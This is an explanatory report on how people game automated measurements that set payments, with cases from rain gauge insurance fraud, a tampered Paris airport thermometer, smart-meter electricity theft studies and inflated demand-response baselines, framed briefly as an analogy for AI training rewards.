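# How people game automated measurements that set their pay, and what this suggests for AI rewards

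## What is payment by automated measurement, and how can it be gamed?

In payment by automated measurement, a device or a computed score, rather than someone's judgement, determines how much money changes hands. An electricity meter sets a household's bill. A tracker in a car sets an insurance discount, and a score computed from medical records sets part of a doctor's bonus. This is cheap to run on a large scale because nobody has to visit each customer or argue over each case. It also gives people who gain from the number a reason to influence it, and they often have access to the device. AI training works similarly, with a computed number called the reward in place of money.

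A crop insurance fraud in Colorado is a good place to start, because the devices were so simple.

### The Colorado rain gauges

Ranchers in the United States can buy Pasture, Rangeland and Forage insurance, a federally subsidised policy that pays out when little rain falls. According to a 2024 Colorado Sun investigation, weather observers divide the region into grid squares 17 miles on a side, each with at least four reliable weather stations. The rancher picks two months that matter for the grass, such as April and May, and a trigger, such as 80% of the long-run average rainfall. If recorded rainfall is at or below the trigger, the policy pays without anyone inspecting the grass. A premium of about $200 buys $2,000 of potential payout. The government pays roughly half the premium, and the rancher's half is due only at the end of the season, when a payout can cover it.

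Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers raised cattle near Springfield, in dry south-eastern Colorado. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, they and others tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017 to make the area look drier than it was. Esch covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires, and detached and tipped over the buckets that collect the rain. Jagers usually laid a disc blade from a plough over a gauge in the town of Lamar. Some of the gauges belonged to the federal weather agency. By the end of June 2017 the conspirators had collected about $3 million.

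Both men pleaded guilty. The court sentenced Esch to two months in prison and Jagers to six, and ordered them to pay a combined $3.1 million in restitution. They agreed to pay another $3.5 million to settle civil claims, which remain allegations except where the guilty pleas admit the same facts. Mark Fox, a farmhand who took part and later became a whistleblower, told the government that the scheme went back to at least 2010. Prosecutors investigated other years but ran into statutes of limitations, so only the 2016–17 tampering has been proven.

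The weather staff noticed the problem early but misunderstood its cause. A rain gauge of this type holds a small seesaw that tips with every hundredth of an inch of water and closes an electrical circuit. Over the winter and spring, forecasters watched storms pass over stations where the seesaw never tipped. A maintenance crew found cut signal wires in Syracuse, Kansas, on New Year's Day 2017. More cut wires turned up in February, then a punched hole, a funnel full of silicone and a cake pan sitting on the Springfield gauge. Through April, technicians filed more than a dozen such tickets. Jennifer Stark, who ran the regional office, told The Colorado Sun that she had wondered about a fault in the gauges, but that neither she nor her staff had thought of sabotage. They learned the motive when crop insurance investigators, who had seen warning signs in the claims but didn't know how the scheme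 worked, contacted them.

In this report, the *payer* is the party that pays, or in other cases charges, according to a measurement. Here it is the federal government, which paid through private insurers that it reimburses. The *measured party* is the party whose payment depends on the measurement. Here that is the ranchers, even though the gauges measured the weather over a whole district and nothing the ranchers did. The *true quantity* is what the payer wants to pay for, in this case a real shortage of rain. The *reading* is the number that the measuring system produces and that determines the payment. *Gaming* means improving the reading or the payment without a matching improvement in the true quantity, whether or not that breaks a rule.

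The government arguably wants to insure lost grass and uses rain only as a stand-in for it. Payments can therefore differ from losses without any gaming, since a rancher whose pasture does fairly well in a dry spring is still entitled to collect.

### Five forms of gaming

Measured parties have five broad ways to game a measurement. The examples here are invented.

- Sensor tampering is interference with the measuring device or its data, so that the reading is false. A household clamps a magnet to its water meter and the dial turns too slowly.
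- In staging, the device stays intact and the measured party changes what it observes. A warehouse earns a bonus for keeping its cold room below 4°C, so the manager stands a tray of ice next to the thermometer.
- Baseline inflation works only where the payment depends on a comparison. The baseline is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, and pushing it up makes later savings look larger. A school learns that next year it will earn money for every litre of water it saves against this year's use, and leaves the taps running until December.
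- Selective counting means choosing which people, sites or periods enter the measurement. A courier firm with a punctuality bonus stops accepting parcels for remote villages.
- Record falsification happens by hand and after the event, when someone enters, alters or invents data. A hotel cleaner on piece rates ticks off twelve rooms after cleaning nine.

Real schemes mix these types. In Colorado the cut wires and the silicone were sensor tampering, but the cake pan is harder to classify. A gauge under a pan still works and correctly records that no water has arrived, so the pan is closer to staging. The Colorado Sun also describes an older case in North Carolina, where a couple who grew tomatoes and their associates, including an insurance agent, took in $9 million between 1997 and 2001. They drew up false histories of past harvests, which is baseline inflation through record falsification.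 Then they staged a hailstorm by throwing buckets of ice cubes into the fields, beating down the plants and photographing the damage.

The obvious defences against tampering do not prevent staging. A seal on the casing or an encrypted data link can protect a meter from magnets and cut wires, but not from the tray of ice. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, call staging "source manipulation" and describe its result as "a true reading of an engineered reality". They contrast it with attacks that corrupt the reported value, such as the one that took over $110 million from the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets in 2022. Their example is a landowner who sells credits for carbon stored in soil. Instruments estimate the carbon from light the soil reflects, and seven of the eight prediction models they tested gave higher estimates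 when the soil was drier. A landowner could therefore dry the site before the measurement and collect money for carbon that is not there. The paper documents no case of a landowner doing this.

### The Paris airport thermometer

A suspected case of staging came to light in April 2026, involving a sensor that neither side of the payment owned. Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events, had a daily contract on the highest temperature in Paris. Payouts depended on readings from a station at Charles de Gaulle airport owned by Météo-France, the national weather service. Pilots and air traffic controllers also rely on the station.

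On the evenings of 6 and 15 April, the temperature there jumped by 4°C and 5°C, each time to the day's high. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on the second evening, the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes after the air had begun to cool. Humidity plunged at about the same time, as it would if something had warmed the air around the instrument. Bets on the two days' contracts totaled about $1.4 million, and each day's volume was more than double the usual for Paris that month.

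One trader bet $119 that the temperature would pass 18°C on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398. The bet was 20 times the trader's typical stake, and the trader later deleted the account, as NPR reported in *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Bubblemaps, an analytics firm, found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. Another user had won $14,000 on the 6 April jump, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, and members of Infoclimat, an association of French weather enthusiasts, had flagged both anomalies to Météo-France. The popular theory that someone heated the sensor with a battery-powered hairdryer comes from online forums, and nobody has confirmed it.

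Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police and told DL News that it was based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the data. ANJ, the French gambling regulator, reports in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) that the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to the national anti-cybercrime office. In July the regulator wrote that sensors "may have been hacked", and later that month Polymarket (2026) said it was in dialogue with the same unit. Neither mentioned an arrest or a charge. The suspicion is well supported by the timing, the bets and the lack of a matching reading at neighbouring stations, but none of these identifies a person or a method. It was staging if someone warmed the air, and sensor tampering if the "physical findings" turn out to be damage to the instrument.

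Météo-France had no stake in the bets, and the agencies that owned the Colorado gauges had nothing to gain from a drought. A disinterested owner has no motive to falsify a reading, but that doesn't protect the payer from anyone else who can reach the device.

How a contract turns raw data into a single number also affects how easily it can be gamed. The Colorado policy added up rain over two months across a grid with several stations, so the conspirators had to reach gauges in many towns before the storms did. The Paris contract used the maximum temperature at one station on one day, so a few minutes of warm air would be enough to raise the result, and normal weather afterwards could not lower it. On 19 April Polymarket switched to the station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, which changed the sensor but left this weakness in place.

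### When distortion is cheaper than the real thing

A simple model covers most of these situations:

payment = rate × reading

reading = true quantity + distortion

A person or company paid according to a measurement can raise the reading by increasing the true quantity or by distorting the measurement. The payment gives them an incentive to use whichever method costs less for the next unit of the reading.

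Suppose a town pays a contractor $10 for every kilogram of litter weighed on the depot's scale. The first kilograms are easy to find and later ones take longer, so the 100th kilogram might cost the contractor $5 to collect and the 200th $10. An honest contractor stops at 200 kg, because the next kilogram would cost more than $10 to collect. The contractor earns $2,000, spends about $1,000 and keeps about $1,000.

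But the contractor can also make the bags heavier by wetting them with a hose. The first kilogram of water costs almost nothing, and each further one costs more because dripping bags attract attention. Suppose the 40th costs $10, and the contractor collects 200 kg of litter and adds 40 kg of water. The scale correctly shows 240 kg. The town pays $2,400, or $12 per kilogram of litter, and the contractor keeps an extra $200 after the cost of the water.

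A stronger incentive does harm when the true quantity has little room to rise. Suppose the town wants cleaner streets and doubles the rate to $20. If there is more litter to find, the contractor collects more of it but also adds more water. If the streets hold only 200 kg of litter, the contractor adds more water without collecting any more litter. On the same cost pattern as before, the contractor now adds 80 kg of water, so the scale shows 280 kg and the town pays $5,600, or $28 per kilogram of litter.

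Both weather cases are at that extreme. A rancher cannot stop the rain and a bettor cannot raise the temperature in Paris, so no honest effort could change either reading. Insurers normally like this, because customers cannot cause the loss by farming carelessly. But it also means that any effort people make to get the payment goes entirely into distorting the reading.

Distorting a measurement carries an expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. In Colorado, it also meant keeping accomplices quiet. The Colorado Sun reports that Esch repeatedly gave Fox, the farmhand, cash and bail money to stay silent, but that Fox told the government anyway.

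### Effort on tasks that nobody measures

A payer can lose out even when every measurement is accurate. The standard explanation comes from an economics paper, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), in which Holmstrom and Milgrom set out to explain why employers pay fixed wages even where good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. In earlier theory, pay served to reward work and allocate risk, and the main difficulty was the trade-off between the two, because a worker who dislikes risk does not want an income that depends on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that this did not explain why fixed wages were so common. They argued that pay also affects how workers divide their effort between tasks.

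In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends on the total effort. Suppose the litter crew also clears storm drains, which nobody measures, and an hour of litter collection yields 20 kg. On a flat wage, the crew has no reason to prefer either job and may as well split the day as the town asks. At $10 a kilogram, each hour spent on the drains costs the crew $200 in lost pay, though the drains are no harder to clear than before. The crew moves to litter, and the scale correctly shows more of it, but the streets flood in the next storm because nobody cleared the drains.

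Their best-known example is teaching. If test scores set a teacher's pay, the teacher has a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. When the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract in their model can be a flat wage, even for a worker who does not mind risk. Another remedy is to give the measurable work to one person on incentive pay and the rest to another on a salary.

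The argument holds only if the tasks compete for the same effort and people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If clearing drains made litter easier to collect, paying for litter would get more drains cleared too. If people wouldn't work without a bonus, a flat wage would produce idleness on every task. When both conditions hold, the model also applies to distortion. Hosing down the bags is another task that competes for the crew's day, and a higher rate per kilogram draws effort into it even though the town wants nobody to do it.

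### Telling gaming from error and from improvement

When a reading moves in the measured party's favour, the cause may be a real improvement, gaming or an honest error. Song and colleagues write this down in one line. Each sensor's reading is

reading = θ + αs + ε

where θ is the true quantity, s is the strength of the manipulation, α is how strongly that particular sensor responds to it, and ε is random error. A real improvement changes θ and gaming changes s. With one sensor nobody can tell the two apart, because a single number cannot settle two unknowns.

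A second sensor helps only if it responds to manipulation differently from the first. Suppose a soil holds 20 grams of carbon per kilogram and the owner dries it with strength 2. Sensor A shifts by 1 for each unit of drying and sensor B by 3, so they read 22 and 26. Dividing the gap of 4 by the difference in sensitivity, 2, gives the strength of the drying, and subtracting its effect from either reading gives 20. If both sensors instead shift by 2 per unit, both read 24, as they would on untouched soil that held 24. Song and colleagues prove that in this second case no payment rule based on the reports alone can deter the owner, so long as the rule never pays an honest owner less for more carbon.

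They tried the method on 37,280 European soil samples with a simulated change in moisture. Ordinary ways of combining the sensors over-credited carbon by up to 57%, while their method stayed close to the true amount. It was less accurate when nobody was cheating, though, and its power to detect manipulation was modest. They also had no soil measured both wet and dry to check the simulation against.

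The neighbouring weather stations in Paris are a very favourable case of this. A real warm spell would affect thermometers both at Charles de Gaulle and across the city, whereas a heat source at the airport would affect only the one there. Colorado was less favourable, because the conspirators tampered with gauges one at a time. Separate interference with each device adds an unknown for every new reading, so comparing the readings no longer settles whether they are genuine. The clue in Colorado came from the visible storms instead.

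A long run of errors in one party's favour is a warning sign, because random errors fall on both sides of the truth regardless of who gains. But it doesn't rule out honest error. A worn gauge can read low for months without anyone touching it, which is roughly what Stark first suspected. The federal agency that oversees crop insurance estimated overpayments of $289 million for 2022, and its review found no errors related to fraud. People can also gain from a false reading without cheating. Investigators in Colorado had to take care not to draw in growers who held policies in the same grid squares and may have unknowingly collected on the fake drought. Evidence about conduct, mainly the testimony of accomplices and the guilty pleas, distinguished Esch and Jagers from those neighbours.

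People can also game a measurement without tampering with the sensor, by getting only the errors that hurt them corrected. Suppose a customer uses $100 of water a month and the meter errs at random, so that half the bills are $110 and half are $90. The customer successfully disputes every high bill and doesn't report the low ones, so the average bill falls to $95. Each dispute is legitimate and each correction is accurate, but the customer now pays 5% too little.

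## Did smart meters reduce electricity theft?

Utilities have been replacing household electricity meters with smart meters for about two decades, usually in part to reduce theft. The evidence that this works is thin. The best trial, in the Kyrgyz Republic, found no significant fall in signs of theft, but the utility never used the functions that could have caught thieves. A weaker study in Ghana found that recorded use rose by 13% after a utility put the meters out of customers' reach and charged for power in advance.

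In these cases the "payer" is the utility, although it charges the customer, who is the measured party. The true quantity is the energy the customer uses. Customers gain from a low reading on an ordinary bill, but where a utility pays them to cut consumption, they can also gain from a high reading before the cut.

### How a smart meter works, and ways around it

An old meter keeps a running total of the energy that passes through it, and an employee writes the total down once a month. A smart meter records energy over short intervals and transmits the readings, usually every 15 to 30 minutes according to Banerjee, Mitra and Roy Chowdhury (2026), in *EnThM*. In the Kyrgyz trial, the readings went to a collecting unit at the neighbourhood transformer, which lowers the voltage for a group of homes, and then to the utility's server. The link works in both directions, so a utility can also cut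 off a customer's supply remotely.

Smart meters send alarms as well as readings. An alarm is a short coded message sent when a sensor detects something abnormal, such as an open cover, a strong magnet, a voltage spike or power flowing to a building with no formal connection. To stop a theft, someone at the utility still has to read the alarm, work out whether it means a fault or a theft, and send a crew.

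People evade meters in three main ways. They can run a wire from the street line straight into the house to bypass the meter, which is staging, like the cake pan on the Colorado rain gauge. They can alter the meter so that it undercounts, which is sensor tampering. Or they can bribe the meter reader to write down a lower number, which is record falsification and takes no technical skill. *Smart meters, electricity losses, and reliability* (Meeks, Omuraliev and colleagues, 2019) lists all three among the common causes of unbilled electricity. Remote readings remove the need for a meter reader, but they don't prevent a bypass, and they give people a reason to bribe other employees.

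### Reprogrammed meters in Puerto Rico

In 2009 a utility in Puerto Rico asked the FBI to investigate widespread theft that it linked to its new smart meters. The FBI sent its findings to industry and police in a May 2010 bulletin, which the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2012) later obtained. Citing confidential sources, the FBI believed that utility employees and former employees of the meter's manufacturer were reprogramming meters for cash and training others to do it. They charged $300 to $1,000 for a home and about $3,000 for a business. They used a port that technicians use to diagnose faults, so the meter stayed sealed and showed no damage. Some customers used a cruder method, putting a magnet on the meter at night while the air conditioning ran.

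An altered meter typically cut the bill by 50% to 75%. It kept sending readings, so it seemed to the utility to be working normally, and no meter reader visited who might have noticed low readings at a house full of air conditioners. When the utility spot-checked its meters, it found that about 10% had been altered. If those customers used an average amount of electricity, between 5% and 7.5% of all electricity use was going unbilled. The FBI thought the losses could reach $400 million a year.

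The altered meters are physical evidence, but the account of who altered them comes from unnamed informants, and KrebsOnSecurity reported no charges. The bulletin didn't name the utility, but the site inferred from the size of the losses that it was the island's public power company, which did not respond to the site's questions.

Banerjee and colleagues propose finding such customers by comparing their use with readings from the same period 12 months earlier. This could catch a sudden drop, but a meter that someone reprogrammed two years ago would look normal, because the readings from a year earlier would also be false.

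### Comparing a transformer with its customers

Utilities can check customers' meters by putting another meter on the transformer and comparing its reading with the sum of the readings from the homes the transformer feeds. This works because energy that enters a neighbourhood must be used there, lost there, or passed on. The transformer's meter is an *independent check*, a second measurement of the same quantity, made with a device the measured party does not control.

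Suppose a transformer feeds 76 homes, and in one month its meter records 40,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) going out. The customers' readings add up to 34,000 kWh, so 6,000 are missing. Wires lose some energy as heat when they carry current, and engineers estimate this loss at 4% of the supply, or 1,600 kWh, based on the cables and the load on them. Unmetered street lamps use another 400 kWh. That leaves 4,000 kWh, a tenth of the supply, which people stole or faulty meters missed.

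The answer depends on an estimate of the physical loss. If the wires really lose 6%, only 3,200 kWh remain unexplained. Errors in the meters matter less. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a paper about finding hidden AI hardware from its electricity use, Parshall (2026) examined data from two meters on either side of a transformer at Caltech. The meters agreed to within 0.02% of the load, although their rated accuracy was only 0.5%.

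This comparison, which engineers call energy balancing, also can only narrow theft down to a neighbourhood. The missing 4,000 kWh could mean that eight homes are bypassing their meters completely or that 16 are hiding half their use, so an inspector still has to visit. But it would detect the Puerto Rican tampering, because reprogramming a house meter lowers the sum of the customers' readings without changing the transformer's reading. It catches a bribed meter reader for the same reason. An employee who can reprogram house meters may also be able to tamper with the transformer's meter, so the check is harder for customers to defeat than for staff.

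The most encouraging result comes from British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 million kWh a year by the early 2010s. Parshall reports that the province's utility, BC Hydro, balanced energy across about 9,000 devices to estimate where the illegal loads were, and eventually cut annual theft by over 80%. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home, which would make the growers unusually easy to find. The reduction was also measured before and after, without a comparison group, so changes in the cannabis trade could explain some of it.

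### The trial in the Kyrgyz Republic

A randomised trial deals with that problem by assigning the new meters at random. For *Impacts of Electricity Quality Improvements* (2023), Meeks, Omuraliev and colleagues worked with a utility in a Kyrgyz city that had no smart meters yet. They randomly chose ten of 20 neighbourhood transformers, and in July and August 2018 the utility put smart meters in all 798 homes on those ten. The 846 homes on the other ten kept their old meters. A few months earlier, the utility had also fitted smart meters to all 20 transformers, so the researchers had the same measurements for both groups.

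The theft result is based on alarms from the transformer meters. In the 2019 version of the study, Meeks and colleagues counted 0.65 possible-theft alarms per transformer per day in the control group and estimated 0.04 fewer in the treatment group. With only 20 transformers, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 alarms a day in either direction, so this difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. The data are compatible with theft alarms disappearing altogether or more than doubling, so we can't conclude that smart meters have no effect on theft.

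An alarm count is also a poorer measure of theft than the missing energy itself. The AEA RCT Registry entry *Impacts of smart meters on losses in electricity distribution* (2023) describes the original plan to calculate that energy by subtracting the household readings from the transformer readings. Neither version of the study bases its theft result on that calculation. The trial was registered in January 2023, well after it had ended, and the entry does not list theft among its main outcomes.

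A bigger limitation is that the utility never connected the meters to its billing system, and its employees went on reading them in person and delivering the bills. The utility also didn't use the functions that could have reduced theft, which the researchers learned only once the rollout was under way. They therefore tested only the effect of installing the meters.

The meters did improve the voltage. It left the normal range an average of 2.3 times a day in the control neighbourhoods and almost never in the treated ones. The 2019 version also reported fewer power cuts, but the 2023 analysis found no significant change in them. The new meters disconnect a home when the voltage becomes unsafe, which gives the customer proof of the problem. Households told the researchers that the utility had usually ignored complaints before, but then had to deal with faults. The meters led to repairs where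 customers wanted and pressed for them, but no customer had a similar reason to press the utility about theft.

In winter, treated households' recorded electricity use rose by 50.6 kWh a month, or about 6%. Less theft would produce the same pattern, because electricity that had bypassed the meter would now be recorded as consumption. Meeks and colleagues instead attribute the rise to better voltage. Treated households bought more electric heaters, and the researchers argue that a drop in theft would not explain the improvement in supply. Their interpretation is plausible, but the alarm data are too imprecise to rule out some reduction in theft as well.

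### Prepaid meters on poles in Ghana

The same ambiguity affects the Ghanaian study more seriously, because it measured only recorded use. In May 2019 the Northern Electricity Distribution Company began installing about 1,000 smart prepaid meters in the town of Berekum. The company put them at the top of the service poles, out of customers' reach, and gave each household a keypad for entering the units it had bought. In *The Impact of Smart Prepaid Metering on Non-Technical Losses in Ghana*, Otchere-Appiah, Takahashi and colleagues (2021) used monthly records from 2018 and 2019 to compare 771 customers who got the new meters with 895 who kept the old ones.

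They subtracted the change in one group from the change in the other, so that the effects of hot weather or a power cut on both groups would cancel out. By this measure, the new meters raised recorded use by 12.7 kWh a month, or 13.2%. The number of customers with readings at or near zero also fell sharply, as it would if some of them had been bypassing their old meters.

This design is weaker than the Kyrgyz one. The utility gave its installers a list with more names than there were meters, and the installers chose whom to switch, supposedly "as if" at random. The two groups' consumption already differed slightly before the switch. Subtracting one group's change in consumption from the other's removes any constant difference, and the researchers found no sign that the difference had been growing before the switch. But they had no data on the households except their electricity records, and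 no direct measurement of theft.

Even if the meters did cause the whole increase, some of it may not be recovered theft. Old meters can undercount because of wear rather than tampering. The data source for switched customers also changed at installation, from the ordinary billing system to the prepaid sales system. But people tend to use less electricity when they pay in advance. *Charging Ahead* (Jack and Smith, 2016) found that electricity use in Cape Town fell by about 13% after a switch to prepaid meters. If customers in Berekum cut back in the same way, the new meters recovered more than 13.2%. The figure could therefore overstate or understate theft, but a large rise in recorded use where one would expect a fall is decent evidence that customers had been getting power without paying for it.

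Otchere-Appiah and colleagues also infer that only households about a quarter of the way up the range of consumption were honest, because recorded use didn't rise at that point in the range. Their method doesn't support this, because it compares the spread of readings before and after smart meters were installed, and a household that stops cheating can move to a different place in the range.

### Why the results differ

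The Ghanaian utility changed several things that the Kyrgyz one did not. The Kyrgyz meters could reduce theft only if someone acted on their alarms, and nobody did. In Berekum, the position of the meter made tampering harder whether or not anyone was watching. The prepaid meters also cut off the supply when the units ran out, without an employee having to decide. And customers could no longer bribe a meter reader to record a lower number. Because the utility made these changes together, the study cannot show which of them reduced theft.

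The threat of disconnection may also affect whether people pay on time. In the 2019 version of the Kyrgyz study, 10.5% of control households said they had paid an electricity bill late, and the share was about six percentage points lower among those with smart meters. Meeks and colleagues think this is because people knew the utility could now cut them off remotely. This finding concerns late payment, however, and doesn't measure theft. Anant Sudarshan, a researcher on a trial in the Indian state of Haryana, warned in EPIC India's *Interview with Dr Anant Sudarshan* that strict enforcement may push people who pay part of their bills into illegal connections, for which they pay nothing. This would be *displacement*, in which a safeguard blocks one form of gaming and another form grows.

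The Haryana trial could help separate these explanations. According to AEA RCT Registry's *The Effect of Smart Metering on Revenue Collection, Electricity Access and Supply* (2020), it covers 23,541 customers in 125 groups, each made up of one meter reader's round. The researchers randomly chose 25 groups in which employees would keep reading every meter. They switched 80% of eligible customers to remote billing in another 75 groups, and all of them in the last 25. Separately, they enabled remote disconnection for either half or 90% of eligible customers in each group. Comparing the groups should show the separate effects of remote billing and the threat of disconnection, and whether neighbours react. But J-PAL's *The Effect of Smart Metering on Revenue Collection, Electricity Access, and Supply* still lists the results as forthcoming. Sudarshan also said that the utility was making only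 limited use of its meters, mainly to automate reading and billing.

A trial in Ethiopia will test bribery more directly. Demeke, Dobermann and colleagues (2026), in *Smart meters for firms in Ethiopia*, enrolled 1,583 businesses in and around Addis Ababa and randomly assigned 786 to receive smart meters six months before the rest. They will track the utility's revenue and the frequency of informal payments. As of March 2026 they had published only the pre-installation survey. They already advise the utility to change staff incentives and oversight along with the meters, and the Puerto Rico case supports that advice. Technicians who install and program meters can still tamper with them, even when the meters are on poles to keep customers away.

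### Losses after large rollouts

National figures from 2025 and 2026 are a poor measure of theft, even where millions of homes have new meters. India had installed 52.8 million by the end of 2025, according to a minister's reply to parliament reported in Energetica India's *India’s Smart Meter Deployment Touches 5.28 Crore Under RDSS* (2026). The reform scheme behind most of the programme is meant to cut "aggregate technical and commercial" losses to 12–15%. PRS, an Indian legislative research organisation, defines these as the share of the electricity a distribution company buys that it isn't paid for. If a company buys 100 units, loses 8 in the wires and 4 to theft, and isn't paid for another 5, its losses are 17%. If it then collected payment for 4 of those 5 units, its losses would fall to 13% with no change in theft.

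State figures suggest that losses can rise or fall for reasons other than smart meters. Rajasthan's losses jumped to 22.1% in the financial year 2023–24 and fell to 15.2% a year later. The Core's *India's discoms turn a profit in FY25* links the jump to weaker bill collection, late government subsidies and gaps in billing. Punjab's losses stood at 19.2% in 2024–25, and the state had installed none of its nearly nine million approved smart meters by March 2025. The same article attributes Punjab's poor year to collection, subsidies and seasonal farm use. Energetica India's *Manohar Lal Reviews Haryana Power Sector* indicates that Haryana's losses had been improving for years before the state's new smart-meter programme began.

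The Indian programme also changes who runs the meters. Private contractors finance, own and operate them before handing them over. Power Line's *RDSS Momentum* (2026) describes the contractors' payments as linked to performance, so they are measured too and have their own interest in what the system records.

Malaysia's national utility detected 5,133 thefts through smart meters from 2021 to 2025, according to Parshall. Somebody there is evidently following up the data, but the count cannot show whether theft went down, since it also rises when there is more theft to find.

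South Africa has had trouble with the prepaid method itself. Customers there buy a token, a code that loads units of electricity onto the meter. Mawson (2026), in *Eskom’s R30bn profit can’t outrun R6bn electricity theft*, reports that theft, meter tampering and a hacked token-vending system cost the national utility, Eskom, 6.6 billion rand, while its smart-meter rollout fell almost 190,000 short of the year's target. Mounting meters on poles would not stop people from using illegal tokens from a hacked system, because a meter that accepts one delivers power as if someone had paid for it.

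## How are firms paid for electricity savings that never happened?

Demand response is the practice of paying customers to use less electricity when supply is tight, for example on a hot afternoon when air conditioning pushes demand close to what power stations can deliver. The payer is usually a grid operator, the organisation that balances supply and demand across a region. It pays for the gap between the baseline, here the customer's estimated use without the payment, and the meter reading:

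payment = price × (baseline − reading)

Even an accurate meter can't measure the baseline, which is an estimate of how much electricity a customer would otherwise have used. Carbon credits depend on the same kind of estimate. Firms have been paid for savings that never happened by raising their baselines and by selling reductions on behalf of customers who hadn't agreed to make any.

Most of the evidence comes from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets in the United States. It investigates firms, publishes findings and imposes penalties. Of the seven main firms in this section, five settled, one never answered the charges and one is still fighting them, so the findings are FERC's, not a court's.

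### A mill that switches off its generator

Suppose a paper mill uses 10 megawatts (MW) around the clock and generates 4 MW of that itself. The grid operator's meter records only the other 6 MW, which the mill draws from the grid. The operator sets the mill's baseline from its meter readings on five weekdays. On those days, the mill turns its generator off during working hours and draws all 10 MW from the grid, so its baseline is 10 MW. Then it turns the generator back on, draws 6 MW as it did before, and gets paid for a 4 MW "reduction".

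If the programme runs for 11 hours a day and pays $60 per megawatt-hour, the mill earns 4 × 11 × $60 = $2,640 a day. At the same price, the extra power it buys on the five baseline days costs $13,200, minus whatever it saves on fuel. The mill therefore breaks even within five days of payments and can keep collecting for as long as the baseline lasts. Its demand on the grid never falls below the usual level, and on the five baseline days it is higher.

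Every reading in this example is correct, but a second meter on the generator would expose the scheme by showing that the mill's total use never changes. The mill draws 6 from the grid and 4 from the generator before the operator sets the baseline, 10 and 0 while it does so, and 6 and 4 afterwards. The operator cannot ignore generators, because a customer who starts an idle one in an emergency does relieve the grid, so it needs to know whether the generator would have been running anyway.

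### The Maine paper mills

FERC found that two paper mills in Maine did almost exactly this in 2007. Both had joined a programme run by ISO New England, the region's grid operator, which set a new customer's baseline from its first five business days. The operator then updated the baseline daily, but skipped any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut consumption. Without this exception, a mill that really cut its use from 10 MW to 6 MW every day would have its baseline fall to 6 MW and stop earning anything. But the exception also let a customer keep its first baseline indefinitely by making offers that the operator would always accept. The lowest permitted offer was $50 per megawatt-hour, and the market price was nearly always higher.

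According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Lincoln Paper and Tissue, the mill's draw from the grid rose from about 16 MW to 19 MW shortly before 7 a.m. on each of the five baseline days and fell back at 6 p.m. It rose mainly because Lincoln had turned down a generator by 3 MW. The extra power cost the mill about $10,000. ISO New England paid $5,015 for the first day of supposed savings and about $446,000 by February 2008. Lincoln kept 85% of this, and the rest went to Constellation, the energy company that had enrolled it.

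The drop in output from Lincoln's generator matched the programme's hours on all five days. The generator was old and had needed more than $300,000 of repairs the previous winter, which could innocently explain low output but less easily explains the timing. Lincoln had also checked with Constellation that having its offers accepted every day would freeze its baseline.

The other mill, Rumford Paper, was much larger and acted on a consultant's advice. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the consultancy, Competitive Energy Services, describes how Richard Silkman, its managing member, proposed turning down Rumford's generator while the grid operator, ISO New England, set the baseline. This raised the mill's draw from the grid from 5–10 MW to 30–45 MW during programme hours. Silkman and the mill expected the extra power to cost about $120,000, and he told Rumford it could earn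 this back within a week. ISO New England paid $36,193 for the first day, roughly in line with his estimate. The consultancy, which received 5% of the proceeds, acknowledged that it had not expected Rumford to reduce its consumption.

FERC's list of enforcement cases gives the outcomes. Rumford settled in March 2013, paying a $10 million penalty and returning $2.8 million. FERC ordered Lincoln to pay $5 million and return $379,016, and went to court to enforce the order. Lincoln filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and settled for the same amounts the next year, neither admitting nor denying the allegations. FERC had also fined the consultancy $7.5 million and Silkman $1.25 million. In 2020 the consultancy settled for $708,159 and returned its share of the proceeds, and Silkman settled for $600,000.

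### The lights at Camden Yards

A baseline drawn from the hours just before an event cannot stay frozen for months, but customers can inflate it before every event. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, allowed a method of this kind that compared a customer's electricity use during an emergency with its use in the two hours before.

On 24 September 2010 PJM declared an emergency in the Baltimore area that would start two hours later. Right after the announcement, the Maryland Stadium Authority turned on the lights at Camden Yards, the Orioles' baseball park, although the team had no game there that day. Turning them off again would make the stadium's reduction look larger. Meanwhile, the lights added to demand on a grid that was about to run short. People in Baltimore noticed them and told PJM.

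The authority took part through Enerwise, an aggregator. Aggregators sign up customers, sell their combined reductions and share the payment with them. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) reports testimony from the authority's staff that Enerwise told them in May 2009 to "turn on everything" they could before an event. This is baseline inflation by staging, because the meter correctly recorded a load that was switched on only to be measured.

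PJM caught the odd pattern in time and made no payments for 2010–11 based on the inflated load. The authority had met its commitments in all three of that year's emergencies without counting the extra load. The $20,726 that Enerwise returned came from a separate problem with backup generators, described below. Enerwise also paid a $780,000 penalty and agreed to spend $500,000 on better metering and controls. It accepted FERC's account of the facts but neither admitted nor denied manipulation.

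### Customers who had agreed to nothing

Grid operators also pay firms for *capacity*, a promise to cut consumption in an emergency. If no emergency comes, the firm keeps the money without having to show a metered reduction. It can therefore sell reductions from customers who know nothing about them.

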